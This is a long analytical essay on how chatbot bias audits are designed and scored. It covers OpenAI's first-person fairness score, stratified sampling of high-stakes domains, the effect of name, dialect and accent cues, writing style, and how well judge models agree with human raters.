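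There are good reasons to expect an error in this direction. The prompts target GPT-4o mini's weaknesses, and a newer model may have different ones that the test doesn't include. OpenAI may also have chosen some prompts partly because GPT-4o mini happened to give unusually stereotyped answers to them at the time. A rerun would then give a lower score even for the same model. If developers use the test to guide their work, they may fix bias in responses to the kinds of request it contains before other kinds.

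OpenAI describes a similar effect elsewhere in its safety testing. For the Astra card, it tested several models on attacks that other models had written to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of the attacks than Astra did, which OpenAI says was expected given the models the attacks had targeted. Prompts chosen because they elicited stereotypes from GPT-4o mini should favour newer models for much the same reason.

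However, bias fell on every tested task after reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that improvements on one kind of request often come with improvements on others. But that result compares two stages in the training of the same model on broad tasks, so it is weak evidence about how a new model would handle prompts that an older one handled poorly.

The undivided score is therefore easier to defend. It measures how often a model shows harmful gender stereotypes on several hundred requests that caused problems in the past, which is a reasonable basis for comparing models. The divided score adds an assumption that OpenAI doesn't test in the GPT-5.6 card. Elsewhere in both cards, OpenAI warns that error rates on difficult prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, and it doesn't try to convert them into rates that do.

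OpenAI already has a more direct method. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content, it took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the use of their data, had the new model write a replacement for the last reply in each, and used a model to label the results. It estimated, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the forecast with that model's actual behavior. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of content.

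A similar test for bias would have the model answer each prompt under two names. Estimating a rate of 0.02% with a standard error a quarter of that size would take 80,000 prompts, enough to expect about 16 harmful pairs. That sample is large but practical, since OpenAI set aside 100,000 random prompts for the 2024 study. Running the same model on the difficult prompts as well would show whether dividing by ten is appropriate for that model.

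OpenAI may stop publishing the score. Its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both have a section on first-person fairness, which in the GPT-5.6 card comes just before the chapter on the company's framework for severe risks. The Astra card, from September 2026, has nine chapters before the one on that framework, on subjects such as health, hallucinations and alignment, and none of them reports a bias score. OpenAI may still be running the test, but readers of those chapters can't tell whether Astra does better or worse than GPT-5.6 on first-person fairness.

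### Sampling high-stakes domains separately

A stratified sample lets auditors measure a representative average and still look closely at rare uses. They divide the conversations into strata, take as many from each as they need, and weight each stratum's rate by its real share of traffic to calculate the overall rate. The table compares a random sample of 20,000 pairs with a stratified sample of the same size for the earlier example, in which a high-stakes domain has 0.5% of traffic and a rate of 10%, and everything else has a rate of 0.05%.

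| | Random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the high-stakes domain | 100 | 5,000 |
| Pairs from everything else | 19,900 | 15,000 |
| Standard error of the high-stakes rate | 3.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Standard error of the rate elsewhere | 0.016 points | 0.018 points |
| Standard error of the overall rate | 0.022 points | 0.018 points |

The stratified sample gives a much better estimate for the high-stakes domain and loses almost nothing elsewhere. It even makes the overall rate more precise, because a random sample might happen to contain 80 high-stakes conversations or 120, and fixing the number removes that source of error. The standard error of the overall rate is

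√(Σ *w*ₖ²σₖ²/*n*ₖ)

where *n*ₖ is the number of pairs from stratum *k* and σₖ is the standard deviation of their scores. For a fixed total, this is smallest when *n*ₖ is proportional to *w*ₖσₖ. In the example, that means taking about 1,260 pairs from the high-stakes domain. Auditors who cared only about the average should therefore still take over 12 times as many as a random sample would give them.

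Without the weights, the average of the 20,000 stratified pairs would be about 2.5%, some 25 times the true overall rate, because a quarter of the pairs come from the domain with the problem. Quoting a figure from a stratified audit without checking whether it is a weighted average can therefore mislead readers.

Eloundou and colleagues have already done part of this. Because they sorted 11.4 million prompts by task before sampling, a task with only 0.18% of traffic could supply its full 20,000 prompts, whereas a random sample of 20,000 would contain about 35 from that task. The main changes would be to choose strata by stakes as well as by frequency, and to publish each stratum's share of traffic. A reasonable set might be medical treatment, mental health, pay and job applications, legal and immigration problems, housing and debt, and everything else. Requests for judgements about another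 person would need their own stratum, in which the auditors vary that person's name instead of the user's.

The required sample depends on how small a problem the auditors want to find. If the true rate in a stratum is 1%, about 1,600 pairs give a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point. The auditors could publish each stratum's share of traffic, number of pairs, and rate with its confidence interval, along with the weighted average across strata. They should choose the strata before they see the results.

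The hardest practical step is finding the rare conversations. Suppose a language model sorts the messages, correctly identifies every one in the high-stakes domain, and wrongly adds 1% of the others. The others are so numerous that these errors would make up two thirds of the stratum, and the measured rate would be about 3.4% instead of 10%. A second, stricter check on the selected messages would reduce the problem. Human reviewers would be more reliable in some cases, but they would have to read private messages about health, debt or family, which OpenAI's use of a language model was partly meant to avoid.

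### What outside researchers can do

Researchers outside the companies can run much of this on public collections of chats. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two that OpenAI used, each have about a million conversations. A domain that makes up 0.5% of them would supply about 5,000 first messages from each collection, before removing duplicates and messages in other languages. That matches the size of the stratified sample above, so outside researchers need not run short of prompts.

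To repeat the OpenAI test, researchers would replace the original answers with new ones generated through the company's API, using the system messages that Eloundou and colleagues published for Custom Instructions. They can't copy the Memory feature exactly, and GPT-4o mini's rates of harmful stereotypes were about 2.15 times as high with Memory as with Custom Instructions. An outside audit using the same prompts and judge could therefore find only about half the bias that users with Memory experience.

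Public chats seem to cover similar subjects to private ones. Eloundou and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 189,000 private prompts and 189,000 public ones on a two-dimensional map. The two sets overlapped considerably, while the decision prompts stood apart. However, the share of chats on each subject may still differ. Medical questions, for example, could make up 2% of one collection and 6% of the other and still occupy the same part of the map. Outsiders can therefore use public chats to estimate the rate in each domain reasonably well, but they can't assume that a public collection gives each domain the right weight.

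They could also build better sets of difficult prompts by searching part of a public collection for prompts on which a new model shows bias, rather than reusing the requests that GPT-4o mini handled badly. They could use the prompts they find to decide which kinds of request to examine, then measure the rates on a separate part of the collection so that chance variation in the answers during the search doesn't affect the result.

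Outsiders depend on the companies for the weights. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that model providers disclose whom they serve, or at least release enough information for external researchers to study fairness. It also asks companies that deploy the models to disclose information about their users and about how they personalise answers. If OpenAI published a short table showing each domain's share of ChatGPT conversations and how often ChatGPT knows the user's name in that domain, outsiders could combine those numbers with their own domain rates to estimate *R* without seeing private messages.

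## How the wording of the prompt changes the result

Auditors who agree on which conversations to count can still get different results because they also choose whose identity to vary, how to reveal it and what else to put in the prompt. Each choice can change the size of a gap between groups, and some can reverse it.

### Naming the user or naming someone else

OpenAI's audit names the user, while the Stanford test and most tests of pain treatment and hiring name someone the user is asking about.

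When a prompt asks about a third party, that person's name is part of the question. If the prompt contains few other facts, the name is one of the only things the model can base its estimate on. A user's own name is usually background information while the user asks about something else, such as a spreadsheet. We therefore expect a third party's name to affect the response more than a user's name does, even if the model has the same associations with the name in both cases.

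The same association can also hurt one person and help another. Suppose a chatbot links a certain name with having less money, and suggests $450 instead of $500 for the piano whenever that name appears. A seller with that name stands to lose $50, whether the seller is the user or the person the user is dealing with, while a user with that name who is buying may save $50. An auditor who recorded only that the name lowered the price would count all three cases as the same result.

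For these reasons, a low rate for users' names and a large gap for sellers' names don't contradict each other. A better comparison would keep the subject fixed and change whose name appears. Tonneau and colleagues provide part of this comparison in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. In their prompts, users ask narrow, high-stakes questions about themselves: whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, and whether an employer or someone else has broken the law. When a background note gave the user's name, much as ChatGPT's Memory would, Black and White users got nearly the same answers on average.

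A targeted test with named users can therefore produce small racial gaps, as OpenAI's audit did. But naming the user may not be why the gaps were small, because the models also differed from those in the Stanford test, and the salary questions included the job, city, education and experience. To isolate the effect, researchers could vary the user's name and the candidate's name in the same request, so that Lakisha and Emily each ask what to offer Lakisha and what to offer Emily.

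### Memory, Custom Instructions and direct statements

Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful gender stereotypes depended on how the prompt gave the user's name. ChatGPT could get a name in two main ways at the time. Memory might hold the note "User's name is Ashley", while Custom Instructions lets users write a profile of themselves, which the researchers filled in with "My name is Ashley." They tested both on all 66 tasks. Mostly the same tasks had high rates both ways (correlation 0.94), but the rates were about twice as high with Memory (slope 2.15, 95% confidence interval 1.98 to 2.32). A task with a rate of 0.2% through Custom Instructions would typically have a rate of about 0.43% through Memory.

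A likely reason is the text that OpenAI places around the profile. It tells the model that the profile appears in every conversation, so "it is not relevant to 99% of requests". It also tells the model to consider silently how closely the request relates to the profile, and to acknowledge the profile only if the two are directly related. An instruction to disregard the name in nearly every case should weaken its effect. However, the researchers did not test the profile without this instruction, and they published no equivalent text for Memory, so another difference between the two features could be responsible.

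If the instruction is the cause, a few sentences that OpenAI could rewrite at any time cut the measured bias by about half. The reduction benefits users, but it is weak evidence about which associations the model has learned. The high correlation also suggests that the audit's ranking of tasks is more reliable than its percentages. The study's chart of the most biased tasks used Custom Instructions, so the rates would probably have been higher with Memory.

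Stating the user's gender outright gave lower rates than using a name, but the pattern across tasks closely matched (correlation 0.98). The researchers tested this on 12 tasks by comparing answers to users whose profile read "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." with answers to users whose profile read only "I live in Canada."

The model may be more careful when a user mentions her gender, but the researchers also changed the comparison. In the test with names they compared women with men, and here they compared women with users whose gender was unstated. Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer to 60% of women, 50% of users of unknown gender and 40% of men. The gap is 20 points between women and men, but 10 points between women and users of unknown gender. The researchers also changed the judge model's instructions, asking it to decide whether either answer was a harmful stereotype in itself,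 rather than which answer a stereotype would assign to which group.

The researchers tried six other profiles, covering religion, disability and being non-binary. The profile for women had by far the highest rates of stereotyped answers overall. Religious profiles had low rates except in stories, and the profiles for hearing and visual impairments had somewhat higher rates in career advice. Users with visual impairments also got noticeably more stereotyped answers when they asked for creative prompts, which people often use to generate images.

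In other studies, such as Anthropic's test of Claude 2.0, stating a person's identity has often moved answers in favour of the group that usually faces discrimination. Young and Matthews therefore expected names to reveal undertreatment of pain that an explicit label would hide, but they found no such effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's hiring test is an exception to the pattern, since stating race lowered non-White candidates' scores. Stating identity directly can therefore produce a different kind of result from using a name, not just a stronger one.

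### What else a name signals

Names also carry information about age, class and religion. Eloundou and colleagues cite work by Swinger and others showing that language models learn these associations to varying degrees. They also cite a survey by Abid and others in which Muslim participants thought their names were among the most likely reasons a model would judge them unfairly.

Researchers' name lists show how hard these extra signals are to avoid. Tonneau and colleagues drew on three published sources, taking 50 names for each combination of race and gender. One list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Minnie, which suggest an elderly woman, while another includes Alaiyah, Jamyah and Kaniya, which suggest a young one. A list of White women's names includes Rivky, Tzipora and Yehudis, which are common among Orthodox Jews, and a list of Black men's names includes Abdul, Mohammad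 and Omar.

Sometimes a name has an association that has little to do with the demographic group it is meant to represent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a couplet. The model wrote about friendship when the user was named Meredith and about bananas when the user was named Chiquita, a name on the list for Black women. The judge model rated this as almost certainly a harmful racial stereotype. The Chiquita banana brand is at least as likely an explanation, although the user might find the couplet offensive either way.

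A name can suggest age, class and religion as well as race, and how much this matters depends on what the auditors want to know. If they want to know whether people called Lakisha get worse answers, the effects of all these associations count, because Lakisha can't choose which ones the chatbot responds to. To find out whether race is the cause, they need names that differ in race but suggest a similar age, class and religion, or enough variety within each racial group to estimate those effects separately.

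### Different cues for the same group

Most researchers choose one cue and present the result as a finding about a group. To test whether this is safe, Tonneau and colleagues put 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They signalled the user's race in four ways:

- a first name in a background note
- a direct statement in a similar note, such as "User is a Black male"
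- dialect, with the question rewritten in African American English
- earlier conversations, taken from real chats by people in that group

They also asked the models to say whether the user was Black or White, with "unknown" as a third option. The table shows how often each model identified the user as Black when the cue was meant to suggest this:

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
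| Direct statement | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| First name, depending on the list | 8.6% to 35.6% | 4.7% to 11.2% | Almost never |
| African American English | 9.7% | 14.5% | Never |
| Earlier conversations | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

A model may refuse to guess someone's race even if the name affects its answers, so these figures could understate how much the models infer from names. Still, a first name seems to be a much weaker signal of race than auditors might assume. This could also explain the low racial rates in OpenAI's audit, which used only first names. The Stanford test added surnames, which probably made race clearer to the model.

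To see whether different cues had the same effect, the researchers measured how much each cue changed the model's answer to each prompt, compared with its answer without a cue, and then correlated these changes. Within the same racial group, the changes caused by names and by direct statements had a correlation of about 0.84. The changes caused by earlier conversations had a correlation of about 0.7 with those caused by the other cues, while for dialect the correlation was only about 0.49. The changes for Black and White users given the same type of cue had a correlation of 0.98, so the type of cue appeared to matter more than the race it suggested.

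Some of this pattern could appear even if the cues had no effect. Each cue's effect is calculated by subtracting the same no-cue answers, so if one of those answers is unusual, every cue will seem to have changed it in the same way. This could be a particular problem for GPT-5.2, which answered each version only once. The dialect results are also noisier, because each question had one dialect version but dozens of names. If no cue had any effect and each question had one answer without a cue and one in dialect, changes averaged over many names would have a correlation of nearly 1 with each other and about 0.7 with the dialect changes.

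The results for bias itself are more convincing. In eight of the nine combinations of three subjects and three models, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender gaps in eight combinations. A researcher who used a single cue would have found a gap in a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

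These counts don't show how large the opposing gaps were, and some were probably small. A cue also isn't correct just because it agrees with the majority. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect disagreed in six of the nine combinations for race, but dialect may be closer to what some users type. Dialect also has no good White equivalent, so the researchers had to compare it with the original standard English.

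OLMo 2 seems to have responded to the language itself rather than to a guess about the user's race, which may explain why dialect has a different effect. It never identified writers of African American English as Black, yet their dialect changed its average answers by 4% to 8%, the largest racial gaps for dialect in any of the three models. Across all nine combinations, a prompt's reading difficulty also predicted the answers.

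### Differences in how people write

As the OpenAI researchers acknowledge, a name swap misses any bias that depends on how people write or what they write about. To see what is missing, let *Q*(*x*, *g*) be the average quality of the answer to message *x* when the chatbot takes the user to be in group *g*. If W stands for women and M for men, and E with a subscript is the average over messages that group sends, the total gap is

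E_W[*Q*(*x*, W)] − E_M[*Q*(*x*, M)] = E_W[*Q*(*x*, W) − *Q*(*x*, M)] + (E_W[*Q*(*x*, M)] − E_M[*Q*(*x*, M)])

A name swap estimates the first term on the right, which is the effect of the user's perceived gender on a fixed set of messages. The second term is the effect of women and men sending different messages. Some of this effect may be harmless, because a difficult question can get a worse answer whoever asks it. But if two people make the same request in different styles and one gets a worse answer, that is closer to what most people would call unfair.

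In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested the effect of style using 427 real requests from WildChat for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 wrote two versions of each request. One used features that linguists have found to be more common in women's writing: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct. The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

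The versions with features more common among women generally got replies in simpler language, especially for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies were also less formal. On a standard formality score, its emails averaged 60.2 for these versions and 63.1 for the direct ones. The evidence for shorter replies is weaker, since the difference in word count was clear mainly for GPT-4's emails.

The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The name had no significant effect on the complexity of the replies, but the effect of style remained. With about a thousand prompts, though, they might have missed differences as small as those OpenAI found with 100,000.

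Van Koevering and Field conclude that hiding names can't fix this kind of bias. This seems right, but the rewritten prompts probably exaggerate the effect on real women. Raters gave the direct versions an average of 4.33 out of 5 for realism, about the same as genuine prompts (4.37). The other versions averaged 3.35. Tag questions are very rare in WildChat, but the rewritten emails contained about one for every two prompts. The rewriting also sometimes changed more than style. One request for a sailing instructor's cover letter gained several sentences and called the instructor "her", although the original gave no gender.

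Suppose a chatbot gives a thorough answer to 90% of direct requests and 80% of hedged ones, whatever the user's name. If women hedge in 40% of their messages and men in 30%, women get thorough answers 86% of the time and men 87%, a gap of 1 point. A test that changed only the names would show no gap, while one that made every woman's message hedged and every man's direct would exaggerate the gap to 10 points.

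The models may also simply have matched the style of the request. The researchers argue against this because the formality of an email prompt explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of the reply. But a link that weak could still account for the gap in the replies, which differed by only about 3 points in formality when the prompts differed by 15. An *R*² of 3.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19, so if prompts and replies varied by similar amounts, a 15-point difference in prompts would predict a difference of about 2.9 points in replies. Politeness is better evidence that the models weren't just copying, because the replies were equally polite even though one set of prompts was far more polite than the other.

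It is also unclear whether the models treated writing style as a sign of gender. Simple classifiers trained on Llama's internal activity could identify a prompt's style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7%. Both worked best at the same layer of the model, which the researchers take as a hint of a shared mechanism. But they report that the two kinds of information seem largely independent within that layer, which fits just as well with a model that responds to style without using gender. The user gets the same reply either way, but the remedy may differ, because training a model to ignore gender won't help if it was responding only to style.

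### Dialect, education and accent

Studies of dialect have found more serious differences. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reports that Hofmann and colleagues showed models tweets in African American English and versions of them in standard English, then asked about the writers. The models linked the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers of several varieties of English rate replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The speakers rated replies to less privileged dialects as more stereotyping, demeaning and condescending.

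Harvey and colleagues point out a problem with the first of these results. Crowdworkers wrote the standard English versions, following instructions to fix punctuation, remove emoticons and write out abbreviations. Many also removed swear words, although they were told to keep most of them. More than 10% of the time, the original tweet contained more swearing than its translation. The models may therefore have reacted partly to informality and profanity, which would make the effect of dialect look larger than it is.

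Harvey and colleagues generate new messages on a relevant subject, using software that applies grammatical features linguists have documented in each dialect. Auditors can then continue the conversation over several messages and check how well the chatbot serves the user. Outsiders can do this too, because it requires only ordinary access to the chatbot. When Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritised English dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. This evidence is useful because it comes from a chatbot that people actually use, although software that applies rules may produce a more uniform dialect than real customers write.

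Eloundou and colleagues describe a related study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), which placed a short description of a user before a multiple-choice question. GPT-4 answered less accurately when the description suggested less education or weaker English. The question's wording stayed the same, so poor grammar can't explain the drop in accuracy. This method is closer to stating an identity in Memory than to testing how a chatbot handles imperfect English. A user with limited English might both be misunderstood and get less accurate answers because of their perceived background.

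Speech adds accent as another cue. *VIBE* (2026) tested audio models with recordings of people who had different first languages. Accent affected answers most when the models gave advice and least when they reviewed job candidates, a common subject of targeted tests. The average bias scores for these two tasks were 8.25 and 1.97 on a second collection of recordings. The order of the models from most to least biased was similar in both collections (correlation 0.76). The second collection has only 24 speakers, so one unusual voice could affect the result for a whole accent, as one unusual name can in a text-based test.

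*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), another study of speech models, used a judge model to compare replies to speakers with six accents. The models were about equally polite to everyone, with 88% of respectfulness comparisons ending in ties, but the helpfulness of their advice differed by accent. For LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness rating was 0.59 points higher for the best-treated accent, Southern British, than for the worst-treated, Eastern European. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap was only 0.14 points, which means little by itself because the highest and lowest of six averages will differ even if accent has no effect. When the judge instead picked the best and worst replies from a group, no accent did significantly better or worse than mainstream US English.

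### Small changes in wording

A minor edit to a prompt can change the result even when it has nothing to do with gender. In the request for ECE projects, changing "5" to "some" removed the difference between the responses to Ashley and Anthony. Eloundou and colleagues describe the effects of such edits as unpredictable.

A large gap on one prompt may therefore reveal little about slightly different prompts. Conversation audits partly avoid this problem because real users word their requests in thousands of ways. Researchers who write their own prompts have to create that variety themselves. If the true gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the average gap is

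√(τ²/*J* + *s*²/(*Jm*))

where *J* is the number of wordings, *m* is the number of answer pairs for each, and *s* is the standard deviation of the chance variation in a single pair. Increasing *m* shrinks only the second part.

Suppose the average gap over all reasonable wordings is 2 percentage points, and τ is 4 points. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a wording picked at random has about a 31% chance of having a gap in the opposite direction, and even a million answers to that wording would not correct the error. With 16 randomly chosen wordings and many answers to each, the chance that their average gap is in the wrong direction falls to about 2%.

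In the Stanford study, running each combination of prompt and name 100 times gave a precise estimate of the gap for a particular prompt, but it could not show whether another way of asking for an opening offer would give the same gap. The car results had a similar direction across six models, which suggests that the direction doesn't depend on the choice of model. The wording could still have affected the results, because all six models answered the same prompt.

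### Adding realistic context

Real requests often contain much more information than test prompts do. An employer might paste in a job advertisement, notes from a colleague and several applications, any of which could affect how a model uses an applicant's name. Facts that determine the answer tend to remove gaps between groups, as a guide price did for cars, but other context can create them.

The results of hiring tests are sensitive to the prompt and hard to predict. Kitahara and Yamaguchi produced large gaps by changing the language of the job advertisement. In an earlier test that Young and Matthews cite, models that wrote hiring emails favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, but the pattern depended heavily on the prompt. A model that treats applicants equally when given only a short profile might not do so when also given a demanding advertisement or a description of the company's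 culture.

The same is true in medicine. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage in which a single sentence of stigmatising language about the patient could change a model's decision, and more such language led to less aggressive treatment. If doctors write such sentences more often about some groups, a model could pass on their bias while treating every race equally in a test that uses identical notes. A name swap would miss this bias, as it misses differences in writing style, because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

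Realistic prompts also make a gap harder to explain. Tonneau and colleagues point out that a bare label changes little except the stated identity, whereas a dialect or a real chat history also changes the prompt's length, tone and subject. They recommend using several realistic cues, measuring what else each one changes, and reporting the results for each cue separately. The same approach would work for context. A hiring test could give every applicant the same job advertisement, repeat the test with several other advertisements, and publish the gap for each.

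## How a difference is scored: stereotype judgements, quality ratings and gaps in outcomes

Two teams could give the same chatbot the same prompts and names and still publish different results, because they may measure different things in the answers. A chatbot can do well on an audit's count of stereotyped pairs and badly on a targeted test's average gap in outcomes, or the other way round.

### A 3% pay gap, scored in different ways

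Suppose users ask what salary to request for a certain job. The chatbot suggests $100,000 on average to users with men's names and $97,000 to users with women's names. Answers within each group vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $10,000. This spread is realistic, since when Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 what salary to offer a lawyer and gave no other details, the standard deviation was about 9% to 10% of the average, judging by the confidence intervals.

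A targeted test compares the averages and finds a gap of $3,000, or 3%. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives an effect size, known as Cohen's *d*, of 0.3.

A judge model compares one pair of answers at a time. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the woman gets the lower figure in 58.4% of pairs and the higher one in 41.6%, so no single pair looks like evidence of anything. OpenAI's instructions also told the judge to ignore minor differences, and $96,000 next to $101,000 could easily pass as one. The net rate depends on how large a difference the judge treats as a stereotype:

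| What the judge flags | Woman's figure lower | Woman's figure higher | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Differences over $20,000 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Any difference | 58.4% | 41.6% | 16.8% |

All three rows describe the same answers. A larger sample would not help in the first row, because a judge that rates every pair harmless will do so no matter how many pairs are tested.

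A frequency can also make a trivial gap look serious. If a chatbot had no randomness and always suggested $100 less to women, the woman's figure would be lower in every pair, but the gap would be only 0.1%.

An average doesn't show how a gap is distributed. A 3% gap could mean that every woman's figure is 3% lower, or that one woman in ten is told to ask for 30% less. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. When Nghiem and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 no biographies, it suggested higher salaries for women than for men as attorneys, DJs and physicians, but lower ones as composers, so a single average over those occupations would hide part of the difference.

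Comparing numbers such as prices or salaries does not detect harm that is only in the wording. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user asked for a joke about Chinese oil demand and expensive desires. The joke mentioned a designer handbag when the user was named Kimberly and a sports car when the user was named Robert. The judge rated this difference a harmful stereotype with complete certainty, and most human raters agreed.

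### How many answers a test needs

The sample must be large enough for the gap to stand out from chance variation. A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. For two groups with the same standard deviation σ and a true gap of δ, the number of answers needed from each group is approximately

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. With a spread of 10% and a gap of 3%, *n* is about 175 answers per group. Raising the power to 90% increases *n* to about 234, and detecting a 1% gap with 80% power requires about 1,570.

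Those figures are for one job, but real users ask about many. If that raised the spread to 40%, an auditor who compared all the women's answers with all the men's would need about 2,800 answers from each group. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem because the job is then the same. Nghiem and colleagues did something similar in their main salary test. Their statistical model gave each biography its own baseline, and they divided the average difference for women's names by the average salary for men's.

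Turning the dollar amounts into verdicts loses some information, but less than one might expect. In the example, detecting the gap would take 175 pairs using the dollar amounts, about 270 using a judge that flags any difference, and about 325 using a judge that flags only differences over $20,000. Whether the judge flags salary differences at all matters most.

With a very large sample, even a negligible gap can be statistically significant. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary to propose in a new graduate's negotiation with Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and sent each version 98,800 prompts, 24,700 for each of four gender conditions. If the answers had a spread of 10%, a test of that size could detect a gap of about 0.25%.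 All four versions showed statistically significant gender gaps, but the gaps between versions were larger, as was the gap between answers to the employee and answers to the employer.

Even a substantial average gap can be hard for users to notice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, the four models' salary gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the answers follow a normal distribution, even the largest gap would leave a randomly chosen woman with a higher figure than a randomly chosen man about 35% of the time, and a man and a woman who compared answers could easily conclude that the chatbot favoured women.

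### How well OpenAI's judge agreed with people

A stereotype rate is only as good as the judge's verdicts, so Eloundou and colleagues asked people to rate some of the same pairs. They chose about 50 pairs for each comparison, all based on public chats, and had 40 people rate each one using instructions similar to the judge's. Half of the raters belonged to each of the two groups in the comparison. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the judge's scores and the average human scores, and repeated this with judge models from other developers:

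| Judge model | Gender | Asian–White | Black–White | Hispanic–White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used in the audit) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The gender result is strong, but the Hispanic–White result is weak. It is also imprecise because it comes from only 43 pairs. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.58.

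Eloundou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have found too few Hispanic–White stereotypes to provide a good range of examples. That may be part of the explanation, but it is less convincing because the largest Llama model reached 0.69 on the same pairs. People's ratings therefore followed a pattern that another model could match and GPT-4o mostly did not. The researchers conclude that judges from other model families don't agree with people substantially better. This holds for gender and the other two racial comparisons, but it seems too general for the Hispanic–White comparison.

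All of these correlations are probably higher than they would be for ordinary chats. The researchers chose pairs from across the range of the judge's scores, including extreme ones, and a wider range usually raises a correlation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own sample of 300 answers. Even so, the correlations between its judges and people ranged from only 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

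### What weak agreement means for the low racial rates

Weak agreement could mean that the judge misses racial stereotypes, flags them where people don't, or both. If it flagged only a third of the stereotypes that people would recognise, a true net rate of 0.3% would be reported as 0.1%. If it raised many false alarms that depended on the user's name, the true rate could be lower than the reported one.

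In most of the published disagreements, the judge flagged a harmful stereotype where people did not. Asked to explain RLHF, a method of training AI models, ChatGPT gave Jun a correct answer and told Brady that it was a medical term for passing gas. The judge rated this as certainly a harmful Asian–White stereotype, but the average human score was close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. When users asked which languages it spoke, ChatGPT gave Rocio a list that included Spanish and told Jenna that it could communicate in English. The judge scored this at 0.97, and people scored it at −0.20.

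These examples don't show that misses are rare, because the researchers listed the largest disagreements among pairs that the judge had mostly rated as extreme. To find misses, people would have to check many pairs that the judge rated harmless. Even if they found no stereotypes in 50 such pairs, the true share could be almost 6%, about 60 times the audit's upper limit for gender. Ruling out a share above 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs. Some misses would cancel out in the net rate, but not if most followed the stereotype.

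The low rates measured for race are therefore some evidence that the chatbot does not often produce obvious racial stereotypes of the kind GPT-4o recognises. But GPT-4o, as the judge, may have been worse at finding racial bias than gender bias, so the rates are not good evidence that racial bias is rarer.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports that human raters struggled to score individual cases consistently and used a narrower range of scores than the judge. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), how much people agree with each other sets a practical limit on how well any judge can agree with them. OpenAI's use of 40 raters makes the average more reliable, but an average of 0.5 can still hide sharp disagreement about whether a pair is harmful.

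Newer judges seem better, at least on simpler questions. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini's stereotype labels matched those of two human annotators almost as well as the annotators' labels matched each other. In two runs on the same 200 answers, the model gave the same stereotype label 94% of the time, and most of the changes were in borderline cases.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge which group, if any, an answer favoured. The model matched a human annotator on 98.8% of 720 labels and missed one of the 305 cases where the annotator saw favouritism. It also reported favouritism in six cases where the annotator saw none, three in each direction, so these errors would cancel out in a net rate. However, the only annotator was one of the study's authors, and deciding which group an answer favours is easier than deciding whether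 a joke is a harmful stereotype. The GPT-5.6 system card still describes GPT-4o as the judge for OpenAI's racial comparisons, and OpenAI could test whether a newer model does better.

### What a quality rating can miss

An answer can be worse without being stereotyped, so Eloundou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rate the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random prompts. GPT-4o rated each answer separately, from 1 to 5, on nine criteria: overall quality, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness, tone and politeness, engagement, and ethical considerations. The differences between women and men were all below 0.1%, the largest difference between racial groups was 0.15%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

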